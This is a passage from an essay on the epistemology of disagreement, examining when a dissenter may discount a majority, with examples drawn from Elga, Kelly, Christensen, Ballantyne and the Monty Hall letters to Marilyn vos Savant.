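If the ratio is 1, their dissent carries no information. The professor who has not read the damaging letter would want to admit the applicant whether or not the letter is accurate, so her opinion is not evidence about its accuracy.

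People who guess also produce a ratio of 1. Priest calls them "inadequate" judges and includes both people who don't care whether what they say is true and people who care but know nothing about the subject. Her example is a philosopher of ethics who is confident that a friend's scratchy throat is nothing serious. Asking him is like shaking a magic eight ball, a toy that gives random answers, so his confidence should neither reassure the friend nor worry them.

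A person can also be right more often than chance and still provide no information about the current case. If roofs cause 60% of the damp patches in buildings like Ana's, a neighbour who blames the roof for every patch will be right 60% of the time. But he would have blamed the roof whatever had caused this patch. His record only reflects how common roof leaks are, and Ana can take that into account without asking him.

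A biased opinion can still be evidence. If the insurance pays for roof damage, the neighbours might blame the roof 95% of the time when it is leaking and 80% of the time when a pipe is. This is a strong bias, but each neighbour who blames the roof still multiplies the odds on it by about 1.19. If all nine blame it, and their opinions are otherwise independent, Ana's credence in the pipe should fall from 0.8 to 0.46. To dismiss their opinions, she would have to show that they would have been almost as likely to blame the roof if a pipe were leaking.

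The ratio is also 1 when everyone else has relied on a source that one knows to be misleading. In Kelly's example of the framed butler, the detectives may be far better than the framer at weighing evidence. He can still ignore their conclusion, because he knows that the evidence he planted would have convinced them, however skilled they were, that the butler was guilty whether or not he was.

Fumerton (2010), in *You Can't Trust a Philosopher*, gives a more ordinary example. He has heard that his department will meet on Friday at 3 p.m., but his colleague Diane believes the meeting is on Thursday at 7 a.m. He also has evidence that someone told her this as a practical joke. Diane has good reason for her belief, but she would give it up if she learned about the joke. Fumerton and the framer can each name the fact that the other person lacks, so neither needs to claim to be the better judge.

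Fumerton's Monty Hall example comes closer to a difference in skill. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens a different door with nothing behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining one. The first choice is right only one time in three, so switching wins the other two times, but most people are sure that it makes no difference. When Fumerton explains why switching is better to people who have not heard of the puzzle, the vast majority vehemently disagree, and he remains just as confident. He used to make the same mistake, knows how it arises, and has good reason to think they would agree if they went through the same reasoning.

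The majority's answer to this puzzle, that switching makes no difference, probably carries no information. It would be correct if the host had opened one of the other doors at random and happened not to reveal the prize. People who have not noticed that the host's knowledge matters will give the same answer to both versions, so we can't learn from their answer which version is being played.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

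Most people who get the Monty Hall puzzle wrong give the same wrong answer. A majority is much more reliable when uninformed people guess at random instead. If 1,000 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and 100 know the answer while 900 toss a coin, about 450 of the coin-tossers will be right and 450 wrong. Their votes roughly cancel out, so the 100 informed people decide the result, and the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. A majority can therefore be reliable even when nine-tenths of the crowd know nothing about the question.

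But if the 900 share a misconception that leads each of them to the wrong answer 60% of the time, about 460 people in the whole crowd will be right and 540 wrong, and the majority will be right less than 1% of the time. Even a misconception that leads about 56% of the uninformed people to the wrong answer is enough to cancel out everyone who knows the right one. If the misconception is any stronger than that, adding more people in the same proportions makes a wrong majority more likely.

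Shared errors usually have a common cause, such as a misleading stain that everyone has seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions noise or heat that impairs everyone's judgment, and lying witnesses who seem honest. We therefore can't judge how reliable a group's majority is just from knowing that many of its members are uninformed. We also need to know whether they tend to give the same wrong answers, which surveys can sometimes reveal.

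### When the majority is worse than chance

The average competence in the crowd with the misconception is 0.46, so an onlooker who knew this should bet against the majority. Priest calls judges who are wrong more often than right "malicious", although they need not mean any harm. She compares them with *The Onion*, a satirical American newspaper that prints invented stories. Someone who vaguely remembers hearing that rabid zebras killed two zookeepers should doubt the memory after finding the story in *The Onion*. Prejudice and false theories can also make people wrong more often than right. Priest suggests that a creationist may make more false claims about human development than someone who has never thought about it, since the second person will sometimes be right by luck.

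This is a much stronger claim than most people intend when they call the majority uninformed. If Ana's nine neighbours each had a competence of 0.4 and judged independently, their unanimous belief in the roof should *raise* her credence in the pipe from 0.8 to over 0.99. She would need good evidence that they are usually wrong about such things, and it is easy to mistake disagreement with oneself for such evidence. In one of Priest's examples, a person who supports an initiative is reassured to learn that a member of the Ku Klux Klan opposes it, because his prejudice leads him to oppose whatever that person supports. There may be good independent reasons to think that racism distorts his judgment of policy. But his record of disagreeing with someone is a record of error only if that person was right each time.

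Without such evidence, it is safer to assume that people do no worse than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an assumption called "tendency to competence", on which people's competence across different questions is 0.55 at least as often as it is 0.45, and likewise for any other equal distances above and below 0.5. This allows for questions that mislead nearly everyone, but anyone who wants to reverse the majority's answer has to show that this question is one of them.

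Ana can also test whether she believes what she says about her neighbours by asking how she would react if they agreed with her. If they are worse than chance, their agreement should worry her, just as Priest thinks moral theorists should re-examine a theory when they find it is popular with the morally depraved. If they are only guessing, their agreement should leave her unmoved. If she would be pleased to hear that all nine now blamed the pipe, then she thinks their opinions are worth something, and she cannot treat them as worthless when they blame the roof.

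### Why being less skilled is not enough

Ana's year as an apprentice is a reason to think that she is better than her neighbours at diagnosing leaks, but it is very little evidence of how good they are. Someone who has never touched a pipe can notice that a patch on the ceiling grows after rain and blame the roof, and would probably not have blamed it if the patch had grown in dry weather. That opinion carries some information because it depends on what is happening to the ceiling, even though the person could not explain how a joint fails. Ana's training also gives her no reason to think that anyone has misled the neighbours, or that untrained people tend to get this kind of question wrong.

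Her training could supply what she needs in another way. She might know that the pipe above the corridor feeds the radiators, and that the heating comes on in cold, wet weather. A leak in that pipe would then make the patch spread on rainy days, just as a leaking roof would. Her neighbours would have seen the same thing and blamed the roof in either case, so their nine opinions would be almost no evidence against the pipe. Her knowledge of the heating would let her dismiss those opinions, and she could explain it to her neighbours in a minute.

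## The same dismissal is open to every side

Ana can explain to her neighbours how the heating pipe could mislead them, and they can check what she tells them. Many people who dismiss a majority have no such explanation and rely on something like a general rule that those who disagree with them about an issue lack the skill to judge it. This rule is circular if the only evidence of other people's lack of skill is that they disagree. It is symmetric, because the people on the other side can follow it too. It undermines itself if applying it consistently would remove the support for one's own view. Avoiding one of these faults doesn't avoid the others. Ana avoids circularity when she points to her apprenticeship, but her argument is still symmetric because the nine can point to their years in the building.

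### Inferring incompetence from disagreement

Suppose someone asks Ana how she knows that her neighbours can't diagnose a leak, and she answers that they blame the roof. She has used her belief about the pipe to judge her neighbours unreliable, and she is now using their supposed unreliability to defend that belief. The blogger Ben Kuhn similarly complains that people who call their opponents biased must already think their own position has the stronger evidence, so they might as well argue about the evidence.

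Disagreement does provide some evidence about skill. Suppose Ana and a neighbour know nothing about each other's ability or their own. Each is equally likely to be a guesser, with a competence of 0.5, or a good judge, with a competence of 0.8. Two good judges working independently disagree 32% of the time, while any pair that includes a guesser disagrees half the time. So when Ana and the neighbour disagree, the probability of being a guesser rises from 50% to about 55% for each of them.

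A lone dissenter is in a worse position, because the crowd's agreement is evidence too. If the nine neighbours had each decided by tossing a coin, all of them would blame the roof only once in 512 times, so they are probably not guessing. They might have copied one another, or the stain might have misled them all, but Ana would need evidence of that.

Sometimes an answer is so strange that it is good evidence of a mistake. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, discusses an example from the philosopher David Christensen in which two friends divide the bill for a modest dinner. One gets $28 and the other gets $280. The first friend can reasonably believe that the second made a mistake, even if the two are usually equally good at arithmetic. Elga's explanation is that, before doing the sum, the first friend would have said that either could be right if they disagreed, but that the second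 would probably be wrong if the second's answer seemed insane.

This explanation works only if just one of them has that reaction. Suppose the second friend finds $28 equally absurd, and each was wrong in about half of their many earlier disputes of this kind. Elga thinks they should then consider themselves equally likely to be right. Similarly, Ana's neighbours may find her pipe as silly as she finds their roof.

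### Bootstrapping from a series of disagreements

Elga uses horse races to show what happens when people favour their own judgment without a prior reason. Two friends who consider each other equally good judges watch a race between Horse A and Horse B. One becomes confident that A won, and the other equally confident that B won. Suppose it were reasonable for the first friend to be 70% sure of being right. The two then judge a long series of races and compare their answers without learning the results.

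After 100 disagreements, the first friend should expect to have been right about 70 times and the other about 30 times. If the first friend treats each disagreement as a separate 70% chance of being right, the probability of having the better record is about 85% after ten disagreements and over 99.99% after 100. The first friend becomes almost certain of being the better judge without checking any results, and the second friend could use the same list to become just as certain of the opposite.

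This is *bootstrapping*, which means concluding that one is the better judge merely from assuming that one was right in each disagreement. Elga takes the word from a debate about perception, where critics objected that one theory of knowledge would let people confirm that their colour vision works just by looking at red walls and noting that each looks red. He concludes that the mistake was to be 70% sure in the first place. According to Elga's *equal weight view*, people who discover a disagreement should be as confident of being right as they would have expected to be before they thought about the question, given the circumstances of the disagreement. The two friends at the races should therefore each be 50% confident.

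People can easily bootstrap without keeping a list. Ana might remember that her neighbours were also wrong about the boiler and the drains. She has a record of their mistakes if the repairs proved them wrong, but if she only means that she disagreed with them at the time, she has no more evidence than the friends at the races.

The argument does not apply to someone who starts with a good reason to think they are more competent. If Ana's competence is 0.8 and a neighbour's is 0.55, she can be about 77% sure of being right whenever the two of them disagree. Before their first disagreement, she would have predicted being right in about 77 of 100, so the list has not made her any more confident in her ability. Whether her confidence is justified depends entirely on her grounds for the figures of 0.8 and 0.55.

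### One rule for every side

Suppose the building next door also has a damp patch, with a single cause. Of its twelve owners, three blame the roof, three a pipe, three a blocked gutter and three condensation. If they all follow the rule, they all keep their opinions, and at least nine of them are wrong. If *k* groups with incompatible views all follow the rule, at most one group keeps a true view. It may be that none does, since the truth could be something that nobody has considered.

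People who follow the rule are right as often as they would have been if they had never heard from anyone else, but they lose what they could have learned from others. For example, nine independent people who are each right 60% of the time would stay at 60% under the rule, while adopting the majority's answer would raise that to 73%.

Each side can also accuse the other of bias. Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) notes that a critic could suspect its author of a conservative bias because he is a well-off straight white man, or of a liberal bias because he is a college-educated atheist Jewish psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. Supporters of colonising the moon may be biased by reading too much science fiction, and opponents by a dislike of new technology. The essay also describes an experiment in which partisans watched a video about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict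 that was meant to be neutral. The pro-Israel viewers thought it favoured the Palestinians, and the pro-Palestinian viewers thought it favoured Israel.

Even when one side clearly has more at stake, it can be hard to know whether to trust that side more or less. A teacher would lose more from a cut in teachers' pay than a plumber would gain in lower taxes, so perhaps we should trust the plumber. But if King Edward and a Jew are debating whether to expel the Jews from England, it would be wrong to discount the Jew's opinion because he has more to lose. Slate Star Codex finds no clear principle that separates these cases and suspects that people choose whichever approach helps their side. The neighbour could argue that living beside the damp patch makes him the best judge of it, and Ana could use the same fact to argue that he is the worst.

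The essay still accepts some accusations of bias, such as pointing out that a drug's manufacturer ran the study that found the drug effective. This may be news to the other person, who can then look for a study by an independent laboratory, whereas telling a man that he is biased because he is a man gives him no new information to check.

### The letters about three doors

In her *Parade* magazine column in September 1990, Marilyn vos Savant correctly told a reader that the contestant in the Monty Hall puzzle should switch doors. *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991) reports her estimate that she had received 10,000 letters since then, most of them disagreeing with her. Nearly 1,000 of the critical letters were signed with a Ph.D. *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host* (Weiner) quotes a later column, which reported that 92% of the letters from the general public and 65% of those from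 universities were against her answer.

These figures do not show what share of the public or of academics would have got the puzzle wrong, because people who think a columnist has made a mistake are more likely to write in. But the letters do show how experts dismissed someone who was right. Robert Sachs, a mathematics professor, told vos Savant that the public's lack of mathematical skill worried him and asked her to confess her error. Posner (1991) quotes many others in *Nation's Mathematicians Guilty of Innumeracy*. One writer with a doctorate suggested she consult a standard textbook on probability. Another thought the country would be in serious trouble if so many people with doctorates were wrong. E. Ray Bobo of Georgetown University asked, "How many irate mathematicians are needed to get you to change your mind?"

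A reader who could not follow either argument might reasonably have sided with the mathematicians, who are usually better at probability than magazine columnists. But most of the critics had made the usual mistake of assuming that the prize was equally likely to be behind either closed door. If they would have written the same letters whether or not vos Savant was right, the answer to Bobo's question is that no number of them would be enough.

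Vos Savant also believed that most of the people who disagreed with her had misjudged the question, and the mathematicians could have said the same about her. But she also proposed a test, asking teachers to have their students play an equivalent game 400 times, staying with the first choice in the first 200 rounds and switching in the rest. Staying would win about 100 of its 200 rounds if her critics were right, and about 67 if she was. A result as low as 67 would be extremely unlikely if the odds were even.

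Tierney tried a smaller version with Monty Hall himself, at Hall's dining table. He won four times out of ten by staying and eight times out of ten by switching. Twenty rounds are not many, but these results are about five times as probable if vos Savant was right as they would be if the odds were even. By then many of her academic critics had accepted her answer, although few wrote to say so. Sachs did, and told Tierney that the episode had been an intense professional embarrassment.

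The puzzle's wording was flawed, though most of the critics missed it. Vos Savant's answer depends on the host always opening a losing door and offering a switch, but *Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* points out that people usually leave this condition out. If the host offers the switch only to contestants who have picked the prize, switching always loses. Hall played this way against Tierney and beat him eight rounds in a row. Vos Savant admitted the ambiguity and said she would not have minded if the professors had raised it. Weiner had written to her with this objection, and he assumed his letter got lost among the thousands of others. Even when most dissenters are repeating one mistake, a few may have noticed a different problem.

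### Discounting the people one relies on

Ana trusts her training because she thinks the plumber who taught her was good at his job. She thinks so partly because his customers recommended him, and most of them knew no more about plumbing than her neighbours do. If untrained people can't tell good plumbing from bad, those recommendations aren't evidence of his skill, and she has one less reason to believe she learned anything useful.

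Ana could answer that customers can tell whether a tap has stopped dripping even if they don't know why it dripped. This is a good answer, but in giving it she accepts that untrained people can judge some things about plumbing, so she has to explain why they can't notice that a patch spreads after rain. People who cite a degree face the same difficulty if their only evidence that their university is good is its reputation among the public or employers outside the subject. Ana would not need anyone's recommendation if she had repaired many leaks herself and seen them stop.

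The rule can also undermine itself when someone applies it again within the group of experts. Suppose Ana listens only to trained plumbers and finds 100 of them. Sixty blame the roof, so she decides that they don't understand old buildings. Of the 40 who blame a pipe, 25 think it is in the cold-water supply, not the heating, so she decides that they don't understand heating. The remaining 15, the only ones she still considers competent, all agree with her. Their agreement is no evidence for her view, because she would have ended up with a unanimous group whether or not she was right.

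A definition of who counts can have the same effect. Kumārila, an Indian philosopher probably of the seventh century, belonged to a Brahmanical school that defended the authority of the Vedas, the ancient scriptures of Hinduism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kumārila* describes Buddhist philosophers as most opposed to his views. Freschi's *Is there any consensus gentium in Indian epistemology?* (2012) discusses an argument in this tradition that the Vedas must be reliable because the *mahājana* accept them. The word can mean "many people" or "great people". Kumārila mocked the Buddhists for claiming that the *mahājana* accepted their views too. He thought they could claim this only by considering "a different continent".

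Freschi explains that the argument always relied only on men of the three upper classes who lived in India. Agreement among many *śūdras*, members of the lowest of the four traditional classes, would have been no evidence for a claim, and perhaps even evidence against it.

It can be reasonable to restrict a poll to people who are able to judge, as Ana does when she consults only plumbers. But the restriction has to pick out people who are more likely to be right. Class and country of birth predict well whether someone grew up revering the Vedas, but a Buddhist would see no reason to think they predict anything more. He could also restrict the poll to people who had studied the Buddha's teachings and get a consensus of his own.

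Elga's theory allows something similar when a dispute extends to many related questions. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed related questions, such as whether people have souls, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of them. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she does not expect Beth to be right about it. The equal weight view therefore allows her to discount Beth's opinion. Elga acknowledges that the people we consider peers on controversial questions will tend to be those who already agree with us.

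One might object that Ann can't assume she is right about the related questions. Elga replies that if she set aside her views on all of them at once, she would have too little of her moral and political outlook left to form any definite opinion of Beth's judgment. The equal weight view would then give her no guidance, but she would also have no basis for calling Beth the worse judge. She can rank Beth below herself on abortion because of what Beth thinks about souls, and on souls because of what Beth thinks about abortion, but Beth can do the same to her. Elga's reply works better for narrower disputes, where two people share most of their outlook and can use it to judge each other. In those cases, he thinks people should defer to one another much more than they do.

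### When one side really is right

An argument with true premises and valid reasoning is still sound when other people use the same form of argument with false premises. A drunk man and a sober woman may both insist that they are fit to drive, but his being wrong is no reason for her to hand over her keys. Similarly, vos Savant and Sachs each thought that the other had misunderstood probability, but only vos Savant was correct.

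In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, which predates *Consensus Gentium*, Kelly defends a version of this reply known as the right-reasons view. He considers two people who are equally intelligent, thoughtful and unbiased, and who have studied the same evidence but reached opposite conclusions. Kelly thinks we shouldn't assume that their positions are symmetrical, because if the evidence supports one conclusion, the person who reached the other has misread it, and this sort of difference ought to matter. The person who read the evidence correctly can reasonably remain confident without claiming to be the better judge in general, just as a chess player can beat an opponent of equal skill.

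Kelly argues that this person can stay confident even if opinions count as further evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a hypothesis, but one person accepts it and an equally good judge rejects it. If the two opinions have equal weight, they cancel out, and the original evidence still supports the hypothesis. This argument is reasonable with one person on each side, but less helpful against a majority. If nine people reject the hypothesis and one accepts it, eight opinions remain after one from each side cancels, and these may outweigh the original evidence. Kelly later accepted in *Consensus Gentium* that nine independent, matching answers to a sum should usually outweigh one's own.

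He also questions whether it should matter how many people actually disagree. Philosophers are divided over Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle about rational choice. If a tyrant killed everyone on one side, the survivors would all agree, but the arguments for the other side would be as strong as before. This is true, but we know that the tyrant would have produced agreement whichever side was right. When people think the question through for themselves, we can learn something about how easy it is to misread the arguments from the number on each side.

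Elga allows that one person may have judged the evidence much better than the other, but he argues that judging better does not give that person any evidence of having done so. Even if the first friend at the races was right far more often, a list of their disagreements without the race results would not show it. Elga recognises that the right-reasons view would permit bootstrapping only to people who really are better judges, but thinks the conclusion would be absurd even for them.

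Kelly's chess comparison does not solve this problem. A player who wins one game need not claim to be stronger than their opponent, but a player who wins 70 games out of 100 should. If people may count each disagreement as a win without anyone checking who was right, then after enough disagreements they will have to conclude that they are better judges.

A defender of Kelly could reply that a race is over in seconds, whereas someone who disagrees about an argument can go through it again. Vos Savant could list the three places where the prize might be and count the cases in which switching wins, which gave her a much better reason for confidence than a glimpse of a horse's nose. But Sachs had also gone through his reasoning, and he was confident enough to publish it under his own name. Both of them would have thought they were following the advice "Stay confident if you have read the evidence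 correctly." Kelly may be right about which of them had the more reasonable belief, but neither could have used his view to find out.

Kelly holds that disagreement is not a good reason for doubt, and he also applies this view to itself. He finds it somewhat unsettling that many people he respects reject the view, but he does not doubt it for that reason. He admits that this consistency is not worth much, because if he gave in to the pressure and changed his mind, his new view would justify the change.

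The symmetry between opponents does not mean that they are equally likely to be right, or that either should suspend judgment. It shows something narrower, which one can state as a ratio like the one for dissent:

P(I think my opponents lack skill | I am right) / P(I think my opponents lack skill | I am wrong)

If people who are wrong think their opponents are uninformed as often as people who are right do, the likelihood ratio is 1, and having the thought should not make anyone more confident. If people think it 90% of the time when they are right and 80% of the time when they are wrong, the ratio is 1.125, which would raise a credence of 0.5 to only about 0.53. Vos Savant's opinion of her critics was therefore very weak evidence that she was right about the doors. The students' results were much stronger evidence, because if she had been wrong, they would have won about half their games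 whether they switched or not.

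## Grounds for discounting that do not assume the answer

Vos Savant could ask students to play the game and count their wins. In many disputes nobody can run such a test, so people have to decide how far to trust each other before they know who is right. The main proposal for doing this fairly is for each side to judge the other's reliability without using the disputed reasoning.

### Setting the disputed reasoning aside

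Christensen calls this requirement *Independence* in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. When Ana decides how much weight to give a neighbour's opinion about the leak, she must not rely on the reasoning that led her to blame the pipe. This rules out "It's the pipe, so he is wrong, so I can ignore him however reliable he usually is." Christensen points out that if this argument were allowed, a non-expert could use it to dismiss any number of experts.

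Independence covers how Ana should assess her neighbours but not how she should use the assessment. On Elga's equal weight view, her confidence that she is right should equal the prior probability that she would be right, given the circumstances of the disagreement. The probability is prior in the sense that it sets aside her reasoning about the leak, even if she didn't assess it earlier in time. If she had made up her mind about the leak before she met her neighbours, she could still ask what she thinks of their judgment apart from that reasoning, much as someone can ask what they think of a celebrity apart from what the tabloids say.

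The circumstances can include how much coffee each person has drunk, how sure each one feels and how absurd each finds the other's answer. Suppose Ana and a neighbour are equally good judges overall, but he can't think clearly in hot weather and she can. If she would expect to be right in 80% of their hot-weather disagreements, she should be 80% sure she is right when they disagree on a hot day. The circumstances cannot include the detailed steps of her argument, because judging those would mean working through the disputed question again.

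The number of people on the other side is an important circumstance for a lone dissenter. Ana should ask how often she would be right if she blamed one thing and nine neighbours, judging separately, all blamed another. If her competence is 0.8 and each of theirs is 0.55, she would be right about 40% of the time, so under Elga's rule their numbers outweigh her greater competence. Elga accepts this, and thinks that one's own answer to a sum should give way to a different answer that 99 peers all reached independently.

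### From dinner bills to crowds

When only two people disagree, the rule can permit a good deal of confidence. Suppose a calculator settled many earlier disputes between the two friends who got $28 and $280 for the same dinner bill. In 20 of those disputes, only the first friend found the other's answer absurd, and was right in 18. If only the first friend finds the other's answer absurd this time, the first friend can be 90% confident of being right, and could have worked out that figure before the bill arrived.

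Christensen discusses a harder case, in which the answers are $43 and $45 and neither is absurd. The first friend has done the sum on paper, checked it, and repeated it several ways on a calculator. The second friend seems to have been just as careful. Many people think the first friend should lose hardly any confidence. Jennifer Lackey and Ernest Sosa conclude from such cases that people may sometimes rely on the disputed reasoning.

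Christensen replies that two sober people who check a simple sum this carefully will almost never sincerely give different answers. If their answers differ, one of them is probably joking, drunk or only pretending to check. The first friend can rule out most of these explanations for himself but not for the other person, and he can do so without relying on his answer of $43. If they had both done the sum once in their heads, the most likely explanation would be an ordinary slip. He could not rule that out for himself, so he should consider the two answers about equally likely.

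This defence is much weaker against a crowd. If nine friends each check the bill carefully and all get $45, the dissenter has to suppose that all nine made the same mistake or that they are joking together. Friends at a dinner might do that, but a shared joke is an implausible explanation for the opinions of nine strangers.

A long series of disagreements can also show that someone is unreliable. Christensen imagines that everyone owns a different almanac. Of these, 99% are right 98% of the time, and the other 1%, from a careless publisher, are right only 1% of the time. One owner has excellent reason to think theirs is a good one. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it about a single fact, the owner should be only about 60% sure of being right. If the stranger's almanac contradicts it about 17 facts in a row, the stranger almost certainly has a bad one, and the owner can trust their own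 again, even about the first fact. The owner is not bootstrapping, because they began with better evidence about their own almanac than about the stranger's.

But the same reasoning can count against a lone dissenter. Suppose nine strangers' almanacs agree with one another and contradict the owner's about all 17 facts. If each stranger chose an almanac separately, the chance that all nine are bad is one in a billion billion. Even an owner who had been 99.99% sure that their almanac was good should conclude that it is bad. The owner could resist this conclusion with evidence that all nine strangers had bought from the careless publisher.

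### Calling a dissenter biased

People often discount dissenters as biased. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines four ways of arguing that a dissenter is biased. He calls the crudest "dogmatic dismissal". It starts from the claim that one's own answer is right, so the dissenter's must be wrong. It then concludes that bias must explain the mistake, because the dissenter is intelligent and well informed and did not merely slip. The argument violates Independence at its first step, and people could use it even against judges they know to be better than themselves.

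Another argument appeals to evidence so strong that it rules out every answer but one. Ballantyne takes an example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who says that some members of the Flat Earth Society are very clever and know about the photographs from space, so something other than ignorance must explain their belief. Ballantyne accepts this argument but thinks we seldom have such strong evidence in the disputes we care about. The argument is also risky under Independence, because people who disagree about a question often disagree about how strong the evidence is.

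A third argument is that one side must be biased, and since I am not, the other side must be. Fumerton reasons roughly like this when he says that he has more self-knowledge than many other academics. Ballantyne objects that people usually check themselves for bias by introspection, which is bad at detecting it. He compares them to a pilot at high altitude who may be short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen can ruin her reasoning while she still feels clear-headed, so she needs an oxygen detector rather than more introspection.

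The physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues studied this effect by sitting in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. In one test, onlookers saw that the two men inside had turned blue and could hardly stand, so they let the pressure rise. In their notes from that moment, the men complained that "some bastard has turned tap".

The most useful of the four arguments is based on a particular cause of bias. Ballantyne takes his example from Christensen. At a contest for high-school musicians, a listener is convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, but he turns out to be Aksel's father. The listener can discount his opinion because parents tend to overrate their children, which is true whoever played better. The father's opinion therefore gives the listener little reason to doubt that Kirsten played better, but discounting it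 should not make the listener more confident than before the father spoke.

To use this argument, the listener needs good reason to think that parenthood biases such judgments and that the man is a parent of one of the players. The listener must also have looked for anything that might correct the bias. If Aksel's father were a professional contest judge with special training in avoiding favouritism, as Ballantyne imagines, knowing that he is the father would not be enough to discount his judgment.

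People can fail to meet each of these requirements. Their theories of bias are sometimes too cynical. They also tend to attribute behaviour to character when circumstances explain it better, for example by assuming that a cyclist crashed because he is reckless when he was only late for an appointment. And they rarely look for reasons to trust an opponent. Ballantyne therefore thinks the argument works in easy cases, such as climate researchers with strong financial incentives from the oil industry, but much less often than people suppose. The argument can also apply to the person who uses it. If the listener is Kirsten's aunt, she has no better claim to impartiality than Aksel's father.

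Bias is a reason to discount a majority only if its cause affects most of the members. If 200 people in a hall prefer Aksel, learning that one of them is his father is a reason to discount only the father's opinion. To discount the majority, a listener would need to learn, for example, that nearly everyone in the hall came from Aksel's school.

### Sorting the common grounds

A good ground for discounting has to be independent of the dispute and favour one side. Ana's training meets the first condition but perhaps not the second, since her neighbours can cite their years in the building. The table sorts the usual grounds by both conditions.

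| Ground | When it is independent of the dispute | Whether both sides can cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | When something other than the judges' own opinions settled the earlier cases | Rarely, if they have judged the same cases |
| Test results | When both sides accept the answer key | Rarely, if they have taken the same test |
| Training | When trained people have done better in cases that someone checked | Often, because each side may have its own training |
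| Time spent | Usually, though time alone does not show accuracy | Very often |
| Incentives | When the incentive would exist whichever answer was true | Very often |
| Credentials | When a person could earn them without accepting the disputed answer | Often |

Credentials are the easiest of these to misuse. Suppose a society of dowsers, who claim to find water with a forked stick, gives a diploma only to people who accept that dowsing works. The diploma shows that its holder has studied dowsing, but a dowser can't use it to discount the opinions of people who think dowsing doesn't work. A certificate from a water company could be a fair ground for discounting if candidates earned it by choosing where to drill and then finding water there.

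Training, time and credentials are reasons to expect a good track record. When both sides have such reasons, comparing them directly is nearly impossible, because nobody can say how many years spent in a building equal one year of plumbing. But if both groups have judged earlier leaks, and repairs showed who was right, the results already reflect whatever their training and experience contributed. A record can also show how often people with a particular incentive were wrong, whereas the incentive alone is only a reason to think they might lean towards an answer.

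Priest's condition applies here too, because an advantage unrelated to the disputed point may not explain the disagreement. A good record of fixing blocked drains is independent of a dispute about a roof, but it may be nearly irrelevant to it.

### Critics of Independence

Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, answers several philosophers who reject the principle. Two of them, Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving, describe a student taking a multiple-choice maths test that sometimes includes decoys, wrong answers that look right at first. The student is about to choose C, notices that this would involve counting a 2 twice, and chooses A. A friend who is equally good at maths chooses C. The student can reasonably think the friend fell for the decoy, and Arsenault and Irving argue that the student knows this from the disputed mathematics itself.

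Christensen answers that the student could have said before the test, "When I think I have spotted a decoy and my friend chooses it, I am usually right." To find out which piece of reasoning matters, he changes the test so that correct answers that look like decoys are as common as real decoys, and in past disputes of this kind the friend was right as often as the student. The student's mathematics, including the suspicion about the 2, is unchanged, but the student can no longer dismiss the friend. So the student's expected record in such disputes must have justified the dismissal in the first version.

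In Kelly's counterexample, someone who has studied the evidence for the Holocaust meets a denier who knows little of it. Kelly thinks this person may dismiss the denier by citing the historical evidence. Christensen replies that the person can instead point out that they have studied reliable sources and the denier has not. If two weather forecasters had the same data and equally good track records, neither could dismiss the other just by pointing to the data.

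Kelly also argues that we don't need Independence, because people should believe what all their evidence supports, including other people's opinions. Christensen tests this with the calculation 2.5 × (9 − 3). In one version, it appears on a multiple-choice test with five options, and the position of the right answer is random. Before reading the question, a student should be 20% confident in option C. After reading it and seeing that C is 15, the student should be almost certain. In the other version, the student works out that the answer is 15, then learns they have taken a drug that leaves people feeling clear-headed but makes them get such calculations wrong four times out of five. The student's confidence should fall to about 20%.

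The total evidence in both versions includes a sum that proves the answer is 15. The proof outweighs the 20% figure in the first version but not in the second, and the rule "believe what all your evidence supports" does not explain why. Independence offers an explanation, which is that the drug gives the student a reason not to rely on the arithmetic. Disagreement can also give someone a reason not to rely on their own reasoning.

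Han van Wietmarschen accepts a weaker principle, which requires people to set aside only the reasoning they carried out, not every argument from the same evidence. This might be enough when someone makes a quick mistake in a test. But a pilot who may be short of oxygen has reason to distrust any calculation she might make about her fuel. The same seems true of someone who knows, before studying a controversial question, that able people have long disagreed about it.

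Christensen's replies to these critics are convincing, mainly because he varies their examples and shows that the verdicts depend on the evidence about reliability. He has more trouble stating the principle exactly. If people have to set aside only their conclusion, the friend with the $43 answer could argue that the share before rounding is $42.87, so $45 must be wrong. If they have to set aside everything that supports the conclusion, they may have too few beliefs left to assess anyone.

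Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*, tries to solve this by setting aside all the direct support for the conclusion while keeping the fact that one reached it. Ana would imagine someone with her training, alertness and likely biases who had blamed a pipe after looking at a patch, and ask how probable it is that such a person is right. This works for most of his examples, but he admits that it works less well when the bias also affects how people assess their own reliability. He describes Isaac, who loathes his country's President and believes that the President is a habitual liar. Isaac suspects that his loathing distorts this belief, but it could also distort his view of his own reliability and of whether the President's supporters are racists or victims of propaganda. Christensen does not know how far Isaac should correct for this, or where Isaac's doubts should stop.

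### When almost everything is in dispute

The dispute between Ann and Beth about abortion raises a similar difficulty. Elga thinks that if Ann set aside all the connected questions, she would have no definite opinion of Beth's judgment. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics or film criticism, but her moral outlook affects whether she thinks those skills go with good moral judgment.

Christensen doubts that so little would remain, since Ann would still know that Beth is intelligent and honest and has heard the main arguments. He also notes that the pressure to change one's mind seems to weaken gradually as a disagreement widens, which is hard to explain if Ann stops having an opinion of Beth at some point.

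Christensen suggests that the answer depends on what people should do when they run out of independent grounds for judging who is more reliable. A strict rule would require them to move towards the other person's view unless they have independent reason to think themselves the better judge. A lenient rule would require them to move only as far as they have independent reason to think the other person equally reliable. He prefers something like the lenient rule. He imagines meeting a man in a foil hat who says that nearly everyone is deluded and that Elvis told him so from a waffle. The man disputes so much that hardly any neutral grounds remain for calling him unreliable. The strict rule would therefore require major changes of belief, which seems absurd.

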